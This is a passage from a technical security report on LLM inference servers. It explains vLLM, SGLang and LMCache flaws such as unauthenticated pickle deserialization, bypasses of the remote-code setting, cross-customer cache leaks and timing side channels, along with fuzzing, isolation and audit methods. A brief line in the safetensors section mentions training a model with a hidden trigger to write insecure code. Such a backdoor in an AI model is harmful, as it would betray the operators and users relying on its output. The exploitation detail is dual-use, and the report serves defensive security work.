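| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on each message's sender, May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None in Oligo's report | Incomplete fixes as of the report |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None in Oligo's report | No fix as of the report |

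Meta and Modular removed the cause by switching to message formats that cannot make the receiver call a function. NVIDIA instead added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver also computes the code and rejects the message if the two differ. This blocks messages from senders without the key, as long as the check comes before unpickling. However, an attacker who takes over one process may be able to read the key and send valid messages to the others.

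The vLLM flaw was in V0, the older of vLLM's two engines, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. Oligo describes the flaw as fixed by the change of engine, but vLLM's advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, says the developers considered the repair too invasive and decided not to make it. Anyone who still turned V0 on and split a model across several machines remained exposed.

That flaw was also harder to exploit than the table suggests. According to Akaoma's *vllm CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, the secondary machines connected to the primary one and unpickled whatever it sent, so an attacker had to control the primary machine already or redirect the traffic. One way to redirect it was ARP cache poisoning, which tricks machines on a local network into sending data to the wrong place. The flaw was mainly a way to get from one compromised machine to all the others.

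Oligo blames copied code for the spread. The evidence is good for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with a comment that it is adapted from vLLM. Oligo also traces Modular's code to vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News (2025) names Meta's flaw as the root cause of the whole group. Meta's flaw was the first that Oligo reported, but that doesn't show NVIDIA's or vLLM's developers copied it. Several teams could have made the same mistake independently, because `recv_pyobj()` is an obvious way to receive a Python object over ZeroMQ.

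Later cases also suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) described a flaw in LightLLM, another inference server, which passed data from a WebSocket connection straight to `pickle.loads()` with no ZeroMQ call involved. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes a similar flaw in KTransformers that did involve ZeroMQ, where the scheduler's socket listened on all of the machine's network interfaces. Orca Security found three more pickle flaws in SGLang. Two let a stranger run code if the operator had exposed SGLang's multimodal generation or its system for splitting inference between machines.

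As with other copied code, a scanner could flag vLLM for CVE-2025-30165 and report nothing about the SGLang file adapted from it.

### Moving the KV cache between machines

Several of these flaws were in code for disaggregated serving, in which one group of machines processes the prompts (prefill) and another generates the replies (decode). The two jobs use a GPU differently, so separating them can improve efficiency. But the prefill machines have to send the KV cache to the decode machines, which requires network connections that a single-machine server doesn't need.

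Mooncake is a system for transferring and storing KV caches, and vLLM can use it for disaggregated serving. In March 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed that this integration unpickled messages from unprotected ZeroMQ sockets. They fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-29783, in version 0.8.0. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) scores it 9.0, assuming an attacker on the same or an adjacent network who already has some privileges.

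Six weeks later they disclosed another, CVE-2025-32444. vLLM's advisory, *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (russellb, 2025), calls it similar to the earlier flaw and quotes the line responsible:

```python
ack = self.sender_ack.recv_pyobj()
```

Judging by the variable names, this line reads an acknowledgement, a message confirming that data has arrived. A few fixed bytes would have been enough. The sockets listened on every network interface, including any connected to the internet. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw, and servers that didn't use Mooncake were not affected by it.

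**PyNcclPipe**, a part of vLLM's V0 engine, also transferred KV caches between GPUs. It sent control messages as pickled objects. vLLM's developers expected that setting `--kv-ip` to a private address would keep the service on the private network. However, PyTorch's TCPStore, the small server through which the processes coordinate, listened on all interfaces whatever the setting and used the address only when connecting to other machines.

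vLLM's developers reported this to PyTorch's, who replied that the behaviour was intentional, according to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*. vLLM 0.8.5 therefore included a workaround that forces TCPStore to listen only on the chosen address. The flaw, CVE-2025-47277, affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. An operator could have followed vLLM's instructions exactly and still had an open port.

**LMCache** stores KV caches outside the GPU so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. On 7 October 2026, the software security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in LMCache's multiprocess mode, which runs the cache as a separate server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that workers connect to this server over ZeroMQ without authentication. The server unpickled part of one type of message while reading the arguments,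 before it checked the message's type.

LMCache listens only on the local machine by default, and JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to servers that other machines can reach. Operators need such a server to share a cache between machines. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, listened on every network interface. The official container images ran LMCache as root, so an attacker would have had full control inside the container. LMCache doesn't open the port when it runs inside a vLLM process.

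No fix existed on the day of disclosure, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as fixed. The developers replaced pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted types, made the example listen only on the local machine, and stopped running the containers as root. They also changed the message format, so operators probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

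The first vulnerable version of LMCache came out in October 2025, a month before Oligo published ShadowMQ. The flaw stayed in the code for about a year, although Oligo had publicly described what to search for.

The LMDeploy flaw shows that closing the internal port may not be enough. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that LMDeploy had an HTTP endpoint for connecting two machines that let the caller choose the address. An attacker could make the engine connect to a machine they controlled, which would then send the engine a malicious pickle. A firewall that blocked only incoming connections to the ZeroMQ port would not have stopped this. The endpoint required no key unless the operator had set one.

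### Trusting everyone on the internal network

vLLM's developers state openly that these internal channels are unprotected. According to vLLM's documentation, all communication between machines is insecure by default, and operators must put the machines on an isolated network.

Part of the risk comes from PyTorch distributed, which coordinates processes that share a model. It accepts connections from anywhere without checks and sends messages unencrypted. PyTorch's security guide says that it omits an authorization protocol for performance reasons and is meant only for internal communication. vLLM uses PyTorch distributed even on a single machine, so someone running one server may still have an internal port open to the network.

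Ray, a framework that spreads Python work over many machines, has even broader trust assumptions. It is designed to run code that users submit, and under its security model, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run any code on any machine in it. vLLM therefore treats everyone in the cluster as equally trusted.

vLLM's RayExecutorV2 component also copies environment variables, which can include credentials, from the machine that starts the server to the workers on other machines. It leaves out a few variables that are specific to each worker and any that the operator has listed in a file. As with the API key's guarded prefixes, a new secret has no protection until someone adds it to the list. If an operator gives a cloud storage key only to the main process, vLLM copies it to every GPU machine, where other programs under the same user account may be able to read it. The developers argue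 that withholding the variables would not be a real barrier, because anyone in the cluster can run code anyway. That is a fair point about Ray, but the default still surprises people who deliberately keep credentials off their GPU machines.

One can also reasonably object to treating every call to `pickle.loads()` as a vulnerability. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53637 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) gives one such call in vLLM 0.6.0 a score of 9.8. In a comment on the record, the maintainers say that vLLM doesn't use the function as the report describes, and that the call is dangerous only if someone exposes an internal interface to a network. They also say they took no part in deciding to assign a CVE.

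GPUs working on one model exchange large blocks of numbers many times for each token. Encrypting them all could slow the server noticeably, which is a good reason to leave that traffic unprotected. Control messages are far smaller, and computing an HMAC for a few kilobytes takes microseconds, while producing a token usually takes milliseconds. Performance is therefore a weak argument for accepting unauthenticated pickles. Modular and LMCache's developers replaced pickle altogether.

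The private network is the more important defence, but it has failed in several ways. TCPStore listened on interfaces that the operator had not chosen, and LMCache's developers published an example that did the same. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. Some of these sockets may not use pickle, so far fewer may be exploitable.

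Even on a properly isolated network, an attacker who gets into one machine can reach the rest. vLLM's documentation warns of one route through its optional code interpreter, whose container may be able to connect to PyTorch distributed on the internal network. Network isolation is still necessary, but it works much better when a single mistake doesn't give an attacker access to every machine.

### Code that comes with a model

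Operators also bring code onto the server themselves when they download a model. A model with a new design may need Python code that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, doesn't include. Its publisher can put the code in the model's repository and name it in the configuration file:

```json
"auto_map": {"AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig"}
```

This entry tells the loader to import the class `ExampleConfig` from a Python file that comes with the model. Importing the file runs the code in it. vLLM is supposed to import the file only if the operator sets `--trust-remote-code`, which is off by default. Its developers have fixed several places where the code ran without this permission.

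| CVE | Where vLLM bypassed the setting | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | The configuration class for a Nemotron model | Before 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | The step that finds the right class for any model | 0.10.1 until 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 and CVE-2026-4944 | The code for NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 | Present in 0.14.1 |

In the first case, reviewing the model's repository might not have helped. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* explains that an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model whose `auto_map` entry pointed to malicious code in a different repository. An operator who read every file in the model's own repository would have found only that reference.

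CVE-2026-22807 was in more general code, so it could affect many kinds of model. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr*, the malicious code ran while the server was starting, before it handled any request. The attacker needed no access to the server, only a way to influence which model it loaded or to change the files in a model directory it already used.

After those repairs, two model files still hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True`, overriding the operator's choice. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* quotes both lines. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* calls the problem an incomplete fix for the two earlier flaws. A test that loads each supported model with the setting off, and fails if any code from the model's repository runs, would catch this kind of mistake wherever it occurs.

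**A check that disappears.** Models can also specify their activation function, a small mathematical function applied between layers. vLLM loads it by name and has to make sure that the name doesn't refer to something dangerous. Until the developers fixed CVE-2026-41523, this check was an `assert` statement. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```python
assert name in permitted_functions
function = load(name)
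```

Python stops with an error if the condition after `assert` is false. But programmers use `assert` mainly to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python removes these statements in optimised mode, which is turned on with the `-O` option or the `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` variable. On a server started that way, only the second line remained, and a malicious model could name a function that ran the model's code. An ordinary `if` statement that raises an error works in both modes.

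Corgea lists a score of 7.5 for this flaw, compared with 8.8 for CVE-2026-22807, probably because the attack requires optimised mode. Changing the attack complexity from low to high, with all other ratings the same, lowers 8.8 to 7.5. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* lists Red Hat's vLLM image for ordinary processors among the affected products.

**Versions that can change.** An operator who wants to run a publisher's code can review it and then pin the model to that revision, so that later changes to the repository have no effect. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a flaw in vLLM that broke this protection (CVE-2026-47155). Everything in the model should come from the pinned revision, including its code, settings, weights and media processor, but in some places vLLM's code failed to pass the revision on. For example, one function passed on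 the model's revision and the operator's permission to run code, but left out the separate setting for the code's revision.

The server could then load the reviewed weights together with code that nobody had reviewed. The publisher, or anyone who broke into the publisher's account, could exploit this by changing the repository after the review. The operator would see nothing unusual in the server's settings, because the pin would still be there.

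vLLM accepts a dictionary called `mm_processor_kwargs` in requests, with settings for preparing images and other media. According to Corgea's list, a client could include `code_revision` in that dictionary, which allowed remote code execution. This flaw, CVE-2026-114053, has a score of 8.1. Its cause is much like that of the `chat_template_kwargs` flaws.

### Tensors from clients

PyTorch saves tensors, which are arrays of numbers, in files that normally contain a pickle. vLLM has also accepted tensors in this format from clients, who can send prompt embeddings instead of text. In versions from 0.10.2 to just before 0.11.1, a client could use these embeddings to corrupt the server's memory (CVE-2025-62164).

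The fault was in the expansion of sparse tensors. To write out the full table, PyTorch uses the positions the client sent to calculate where each value belongs in memory. For a table of 4 rows and 5 columns, with rows and columns numbered from 0 and four bytes per value, the calculation goes like this:

```
memory for the full table     4 × 5 × 4 bytes     = 80 bytes
value at row 2, column 3      (2 × 5 + 3) × 4     = byte 52
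value at "row 900", column 3  (900 × 5 + 3) × 4   = byte 18,012
```

The last position is far outside the table. If nothing checks the row number, PyTorch writes the value there anyway and overwrites whatever the server had stored. This could crash the server or possibly allow remote code execution. PyTorch has a check for this, but it has been off by default since version 2.8.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026). Because vLLM called `torch.load()` without enough validation of its own, upgrading PyTorch could make the server vulnerable.

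The repair in version 0.11.1 was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) covers additional protection against the same flaw and lists versions before 0.13.0 as affected. NVD's analysts rated the damage as a crash only, while Corgea gives the same record a score of 8.8. Corgea also lists CVE-2026-73557, in which a client could get around the repair by sending several parts of a prompt at once. This probably worked because PyTorch's check is turned on or off for the whole process, so code handling one part could turn it off while another part was still loading.

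### What safetensors prevents

vLLM used to load some model weights with `torch.load()` and no restriction on what the pickle could do. A malicious weights file could therefore run code, until the developers fixed this in version 0.7.0 (CVE-2025-24357). PyTorch has an option, `weights_only=True`, that limits a pickle to a short list of permitted functions and types. Even this was not fully safe: Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050122* (2026) describes CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious model run code with the option on.

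Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid pickle altogether. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header follows in JSON, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The header for a file with a single small tensor could be:

```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
```

The file's header gives each tensor's name, number format, dimensions and position. F16 numbers take two bytes each, so a 2-by-3 tensor needs 12 bytes, and the loader can check that size against the offsets before reading the data. Nothing in the format can make the loader call a function. Loader developers can still make memory-handling mistakes, but they have far less to get right than with pickle.

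The safetensors format covers only the weights. A repository that uses it can also contain Python code for `auto_map`, a chat template and a configuration file that names an activation function, so all the flaws in the previous table could affect a model with safetensors weights. Some repositories also offer the same weights in an older pickle-based file, and the safetensors copy doesn't protect a server that loads the pickle file.

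Safetensors also doesn't show what a model will do or who made it. Someone can train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the file will still be valid. The format has no built-in signature, so an attacker with write access to the file can swap in another valid one. To detect the swap, an operator needs a hash of the original file from a source the attacker can't change.

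## Leaks and interference between users of one server

Customers who share a vLLM server also share its batches and its KV cache, so a mistake in handling either can let one customer's request affect another's.

Batching saves money because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, which takes as long for one request as for fifty. Each token in a batch has its own row in a large table, and each GPU routine, called a kernel, has to read the right rows. Requests that run at different times can also use the same memory, because the engine gives a finished request's KV cache blocks to a later one, usually without erasing them first.

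### Reading the wrong memory

vLLM's advisory for CVE-2026-73558 describes a kernel that could read the wrong row. To find where a token's data began, the kernel multiplied the row number by twice the layer's width. A 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, and larger results wrap around to zero. With a width of 32,768, the calculation goes wrong at row 65,536:

```
row 65,535   65,535 × 2 × 32,768 = 4,294,901,760
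row 65,536   65,536 × 2 × 32,768 = 4,294,967,296, which wraps to 0
```

The kernel would then process row 0, which might belong to someone else, so a customer could receive some or all of another customer's result. Few servers process that many tokens in one step, so most were probably safe. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.27.0.

Data left in GPU memory can also leak. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53923 vllm* (2026) describes a flaw in how vLLM unpacked models stored in GGUF, a file format for compressed models. vLLM reserved memory for the whole result, but a number too large for its variable could make it fill only part of that memory. The rest still held whatever the GPU had stored there before, possibly data from other users' requests. The flaw was present from version 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0.

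*GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises Cloudflare's report on a data leak between its customers. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 replies from the model GLM-5.3 contained leftover text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare ran the model on SGLang, with separate machines for prefill and decode. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this before launch and assumed that SGLang would reject longer prompts with an error. All 155 replies were to prompts above the smaller limit. The security researcher Gadi Evron reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme.

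### Fuzzing with timed requests

Sending one request at a time wouldn't reveal most faults of this kind, because they depend on what else the server is doing. Zhao and colleagues therefore built GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests many requests together. A fuzzer, one of several tools for auditing software, generates test inputs, keeps changing them and watches for failures. GRIEF's inputs are timed series of events, called traces. A short one could look like this:

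```
 0 ms   send request 1 (prompt A)
 3 ms   send request 2 (prompt B)
40 ms   cancel request 1
42 ms   send request 3 (prompt A)
```

GRIEF changes traces by shifting event times, adding or removing events, and joining parts of different traces. It keeps the traces that cause unusual delays or memory use and changes them further. It can also combine a part that fills the KV cache with one that puts the cache under pressure, which makes errors in reusing blocks more likely.

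A different answer to the same prompt is not enough to show a fault. Even when the model always picks the most probable token, small rounding differences can change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally probable. GRIEF replays each suspicious trace, finds the first token that differs from the original output and compares the probabilities of both tokens in the replay. These numbers are invented for illustration:

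| | Original token | Replay token | Difference in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably rounding | 47% | 49% | 0.04 |
| Probably a fault | 0.1% | 98% | 6.9 |

GRIEF dismisses a case if the original token is still among the most probable ones and the difference is below a set threshold. If the server reports what happens to its cache blocks, GRIEF can also check for blocks that the wrong request has reused. It reports such a finding only if at least two thirds of the repeat runs show it.

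The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine with a small model of 0.5 billion parameters. They report 15 suspected flaws, 10 of which the developers confirmed, but the paper's own breakdown adds up to only 13:

| Type of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

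### Wrong answers and a disputed CVE

One of the findings in the first row became CVE-2026-7141. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141* gives the original explanation, that recycled cache blocks kept old data. If a request only partly filled its last block, the unused slots could contain infinities or invalid numbers. The engine gives unused slots a weight of zero to cancel them, but in computer arithmetic zero times infinity is an invalid number, which can spread through the calculation. SentinelOne also calls the flaw remote code execution, but nothing in this mechanism supports that.

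Zhao and colleagues tested the effect with school maths problems and a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request and ten times alongside one designed to trigger the fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from a relative. The model gave the correct answer, 87, in all ten solo runs. In all ten runs with the trigger, it left out the first 24 and answered 63. In another problem, the model repeated its working until it ran out of space. In a third, it gave a wrong answer and then worked out the right one.

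GCVE (2026) now marks the CVE as disputed and reports that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. It quotes a third party who thinks the cause may be rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and vLLM may use kernels that add in different orders depending on which requests it has grouped together.

Two details of the experiment fit the rounding explanation. First, when the researchers replaced the text of the trigger request with unrelated text, the victims' wrong answers stayed exactly the same. If data from the trigger request had got into the calculation, we would expect different text to change those answers. Second, in the outfit problem, the right and wrong outputs first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other has "24 multiplied by 2". It looks like the two wordings were almost equally probable and the model happened to follow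 a worse line of reasoning after one of them.

There is also evidence against rounding. Answers stayed stable alongside a normal request, GRIEF's probability check is meant to filter out rounding, and the paper counts all seven findings of this type as confirmed by developers. vLLM has a setting, `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, that makes results independent of how requests are grouped. If the wrong answers persisted with it on, rounding could not be the cause, but if they disappeared, the cause would still be uncertain because the setting also changes which kernels run. For now, rounding seems at least as likely as stale data, and the published examples don't show one customer's text reaching another.

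### One client stopping everyone else

The other two case studies have stronger evidence. In the first, eight clients sent requests to a vLLM server while a ninth repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, one at a time.

| Phase | Victims' requests | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 completed | 12.1 ms |
| During, 47 minutes | 16 received a first token | 18.8 s |
| After | 3,552 completed | 12.2 ms |

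The server reported no errors and recovered as soon as the ninth client stopped. A limit on simultaneous requests per customer would not have helped, because this client sent only one request at a time.

A trace of the operating system showed that the attacker's requests added CPU work at each step, and that it kept pausing EngineCore. The GPU sat idle between bursts of work, so the victims were not simply waiting for it to finish a long job. vLLM's scheduler can share GPU time fairly between requests, but it runs inside EngineCore, so it was paused too.

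The second case was a crash in an SGLang server running a model with two LoRA adapters, which GRIEF found in about two minutes. The trace had 53 events and combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for the base model and both adapters, and a burst of requests for one adapter. SGLang could handle each condition alone, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the set actually loaded, and a check then stopped the server. Replaying the saved trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server kept working normally for a while after the requests that caused the fault, so an operator reading the log would see successful replies just before the crash.

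All these tests used small models, a single GPU and servers the researchers controlled. A larger model spends longer on the GPU at each step, so extra CPU work would probably slow it by a smaller percentage. The paper withholds the exact triggers, which protects unpatched servers but makes the results harder to check. In this threat model, the attacker can't choose the victim or the content of the wrong answer.

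### Guessing prompts from response times

An attacker can also learn about other customers' prompts even when the KV cache works as intended. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM reuses the stored blocks and the first token arrives sooner. Suppose a clinic's application begins every prompt with "Summarise the record of" and a patient's name. Another customer could send that opening with different names, and an unusually fast first token would suggest that the clinic had recently asked about the person named.

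OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* describes a test of this leak, CVE-2025-46570, on a 70-billion-parameter model. The test measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply with a matching prefix is faster than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.99 for an eight-token match and 0.571 for a one-token match. The one-token result is only slightly better than guessing, though the advisory says an attacker can reasonably detect even that match.

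The test used blocks of two tokens, while vLLM's blocks usually hold 16 or more. vLLM reuses only full blocks, so a real attacker normally has to get at least 16 tokens right before the timing changes. The attacker must also know the exact text before the secret part. Each guess enters the cache, so an attacker who repeats one to get a more reliable measurement may only detect their own earlier request. These obstacles help explain the advisory's low severity rating. They matter less when a prompt follows a known template and the secret is one of a short list of names.

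Since version 0.9.0, a client or gateway can prevent these matches by adding a `cache_salt` to each request. vLLM identifies a cached block by a hash of its contents and of the block before it, and mixes the salt into the first:

```
block 1   hash(salt, tokens 1 to 16)
block 2   hash(hash of block 1, tokens 17 to 32)
block 3   hash(hash of block 2, tokens 33 to 48)
```

A different salt changes every hash in the chain, so customers with different salts can't match each other's blocks even if their prompts are identical. The salt has to be secret, because an attacker who guesses it (if it is the customer's account name, for example) can put it in their own requests and match that customer's blocks. vLLM's documentation recommends a salt of 256 random bits.

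Salting is optional, and requests without a salt still share one cache. A scanner will report CVE-2025-46570 as fixed in any version from 0.9.0 on, even on a server where nobody uses salts.

Giving each customer a separate salt prevents the server from reusing cached work across customers. If 1,000 customers use an application with the same 2,000-token instructions, a server without salts can process those instructions once and share the result. With a salt for each customer, it has to process two million tokens and store 1,000 copies. llm-d's *kvcache wins you can see* puts the cost of uncached tokens at ten times that of cached ones. Operators can regain some reuse by giving one salt to everyone in the same organisation, if it is safe for those people to learn about each other's prompts.

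The server also has to keep the salt through every step of a request. In 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-105752, which Corgea lists with a score of 3.1. It affected Harmony, the message format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. When such a model uses a tool, the server adds the tool's result to the conversation and has the model continue. vLLM dropped the salt from that continuation, which exposed the conversation to timing attacks again. Corgea also lists CVE-2026-105756, in which a badly formed salt could shut down EngineCore on servers that used LMCache's multiprocess mode.

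Reuse is safe only if different prompts never get the same hash. OSV's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) describes how an attacker could construct prompts with matching hashes, so that the server reused cache contents from a different text. The developers fixed this in version 0.7.2. vLLM now supports SHA-256, which makes such collisions impractical. It also offers xxhash, a faster function that was not designed to resist deliberate collisions.

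### Shared names for images and audio

vLLM also caches processed media. Hashing a large video takes time, so a client can send an identifier, called a `uuid`, for vLLM to use instead. If two customers use the same identifier for different files, both get results based on whichever file arrived first. Two applications that each call their first upload `image-1` could do this by accident. One customer would get a description of the other's picture, and an attacker could guess identifiers on purpose.

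vLLM's developers leave it to clients to choose random identifiers. That protects a careful customer, whose identifiers nobody can guess, but an operator can't be sure that every customer will be careful. A salt gives partial protection. The documentation says that it separates the prefix cache, but identifiers also control two other caches, for prepared media and for the output of the image or audio encoder. A gateway could instead remove the identifiers, and vLLM would go back to hashing the files.

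That hashing has also had flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Incomplete comparison with missing factors in vLLM* (2026) describes CVE-2025-46722, in which vLLM hashed only an image's raw pixel data. An image 30 pixels wide and 100 high could therefore get the same hash as one 100 wide and 30 high. VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning* reports a similar omission in SGLang, whose hash also leaves out which customer sent the file.

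### Tracking who owns each piece of data

Serving software has so many caches and kernels that developers are unlikely to find every mistake of this kind. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would stop many of these leaks even if that software had a flaw or an attacker had taken it over.

They demonstrated the danger by exploiting an old flaw in vLLM's model loading to replace the function that looks up a request's cache blocks. The replacement always returned the first request's blocks. Two users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, and both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!". The kernels were unmodified but had received the wrong block numbers.

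GIFT puts a small program, the monitor, between vLLM and the GPU. Each user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. vLLM can schedule the encrypted tokens without reading them because scheduling depends on the number of tokens, not their meaning. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records who owns each region of GPU memory. It checks every kernel before it runs and stops any that would mix two users' data. In the Alice and Bob attack, it would stop the kernel that combines Bob's prompt with Alice's cache blocks. The monitor encrypts each result with the owner's key before vLLM receives it.

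Checking every number on the GPU would be far too slow, since earlier software that did so made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT instead records one owner for a whole row or cache block, and its developers work out in advance how each kernel moves data. For a simple kernel handling 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, this reduces about 1.15 million tracking operations to 65. The monitor performs these operations on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier kernels.

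| Setup | Largest loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| GIFT with vLLM | 4.1% |
| GIFT with DistServe, another serving system | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC with vLLM | 3.2% |
| GIFT-CC with DistServe | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | 10.7% |

GIFT-CC uses special hardware to protect the data from the cloud provider too. The researchers measured GIFT and GIFT-CC on different GPUs, so the lower figure for GIFT-CC with vLLM doesn't mean the extra protection saves time. (In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.)

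GIFT also blocks kernels from reading memory that has no recorded owner, which should prevent many leaks of leftover data. It may miss an error inside a kernel, such as the row calculation that wrapped to zero. The monitor relies on handwritten rules that people checked with an analysis tool, and that check would have to cover batches large enough to trigger the error.

GIFT reduces throughput by only a few percent, but adopting it would require changes to clients, because ordinary applications send plain text. Chat templates, tool parsers and structured output need to read or change text that GIFT hides from vLLM, so developers would have to move those features into the monitor or onto the user's device. GIFT also leaves timing leaks, denial of service and wrong answers out of scope, so operators would still need salts and some protection against a client like the one that stalled the other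 eight.

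## How audits find flaws in serving software

In a source-code audit, people read a program's code to look for mistakes, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. They don't need a running server, as fuzzers such as GRIEF do. X41's auditors found the Host header flaw while reading vLLM's code.

### The audit of vLLM

In September 2025, OSTIF's founder used vLLM's forum to offer the project's developers a free security review (Derek_OSTIF, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*). A maintainer welcomed the idea but said the project most needed people to help fix problems. The founder promised help with both the existing backlog and any new problems the review found.

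Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on open-source software, funded the audit. OSTIF managed it and X41 carried it out. According to OSTIF, a senior security expert at X41 found the Host header flaw by manual analysis.

The full report does not appear to be public. X41 D-Sec's list of published audits did not include vLLM in February 2026, though that was only weeks after the discovery. In the middle of the year, Woeste (2026), OSTIF's communications manager, listed the reviews OSTIF had published with Alpha-Omega that quarter. vLLM was not among them, but five unnamed engagements were still under way. The audit's scope, length in person-days and findings by severity are therefore unknown. The only results publicly linked to it are BadHost and the bypass of vLLM's key check, which doesn't mean that the rest of the code passed.

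Woeste's *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!* summarizes an audit report on ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Trail of Bits did the audit in January and February 2026, concentrating on model files, memory safety and input checks. Its engineers reported 42 findings: 8 of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and 1 undetermined. They also checked the developers' fixes and warned that the project still needed a review of all its components.

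Audits of other projects can help vLLM too. The reviews that OSTIF published in mid-2026 included Requests and urllib3, two libraries that vLLM uses.

### From vLLM's key check to Starlette

An audit normally begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and what they can already do. Korczynski and Korczynski, who reviewed 25 AI projects for the security company Ada Logics, first looked at each project's purpose, users and likely deployment, and at which endpoints received untrusted input. For vLLM, one obvious attacker is a stranger who can connect to the server but has no key.

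The auditors then list everything this attacker can supply. A stranger's inputs include the request line, every header and the body, while a model publisher's include the configuration, the weights and the chat template. With this list, the auditors can trace each value used in a security decision back to its origin.

X41 has not published a step-by-step account of this work. But tracing the path in vLLM's old key check, which CIRCL reproduces, gives:

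```
url_path                what the check compares with "/v1"
URL(scope=scope).path   Starlette builds a URL and parses it
Host header             part of the text that Starlette parses
the client              writes the Host header
```

The check therefore depended on text from the client, which is safe only if something rejects a malformed Host header before it reaches the check. That depends on Starlette and uvicorn, not on vLLM's code, so an auditor has to read or test those libraries, as X41 did with four ASGI servers.

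The next step is a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. The one in X41 D-Sec's advisory is a short Starlette program that doesn't include vLLM, so it shows that the fault is in Starlette. The maintainers can also run it themselves, which saves them time.

X41 sent the demonstration privately to Starlette's developers. It had set out to audit other software, and the advisory describes that audit as "unrelated". If X41 had only told vLLM's developers to read `scope["path"]`, vLLM would have been protected, but every other program with the same kind of middleware would have remained exposed.

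*BadHost CVE-2026-48710*, the main page of this flaw's website, credits Larry Yuan and nic-lovin with discovering it independently of the audit.

### Searching other projects for the same mistake

Once researchers understand a flaw, they can look for the same mistake elsewhere. This is variant analysis. X41's published search rules are for two tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep finds code with a given structure, regardless of details such as spacing. CodeQL turns a program into a database, and a researcher can then ask where a particular value goes. Here is a simplified example of code that such a search should find:

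```python
path = request.url.path
write_to_log(path)
if path.startswith("/admin"):
    return refuse()
```

A plain text search for `if request.url.path` would miss code that stores the path in a variable before checking it. A CodeQL query can follow the value from the assignment to the check. It can also leave out programs that only write the path to a log, where a wrong value does much less harm. The rules also need to cover other ways of getting the same value. vLLM's check used Starlette's `URL` class directly, so a search for `request.url` would have missed the code that led X41 to the flaw.

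According to *BadHost CVE-2026-48710*, more than 400,000 projects on GitHub depend on Starlette, which is too many to review by hand. A match from an automated search is only a candidate, because the middleware might use the path for something harmless, such as choosing a language, or a later check might protect the endpoint. X41 confirmed its findings by building working attacks in a laboratory. Amazon Web Services helped pay for analysing affected projects and warning their developers.

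The scanner on the flaw's website checks for the same mistake without source code. It first confirms that an endpoint rejects requests that lack credentials. Then it puts a random path in the Host header, which gets past a blocklist. If that fails, it tries known public paths, which can get past an allowlist.

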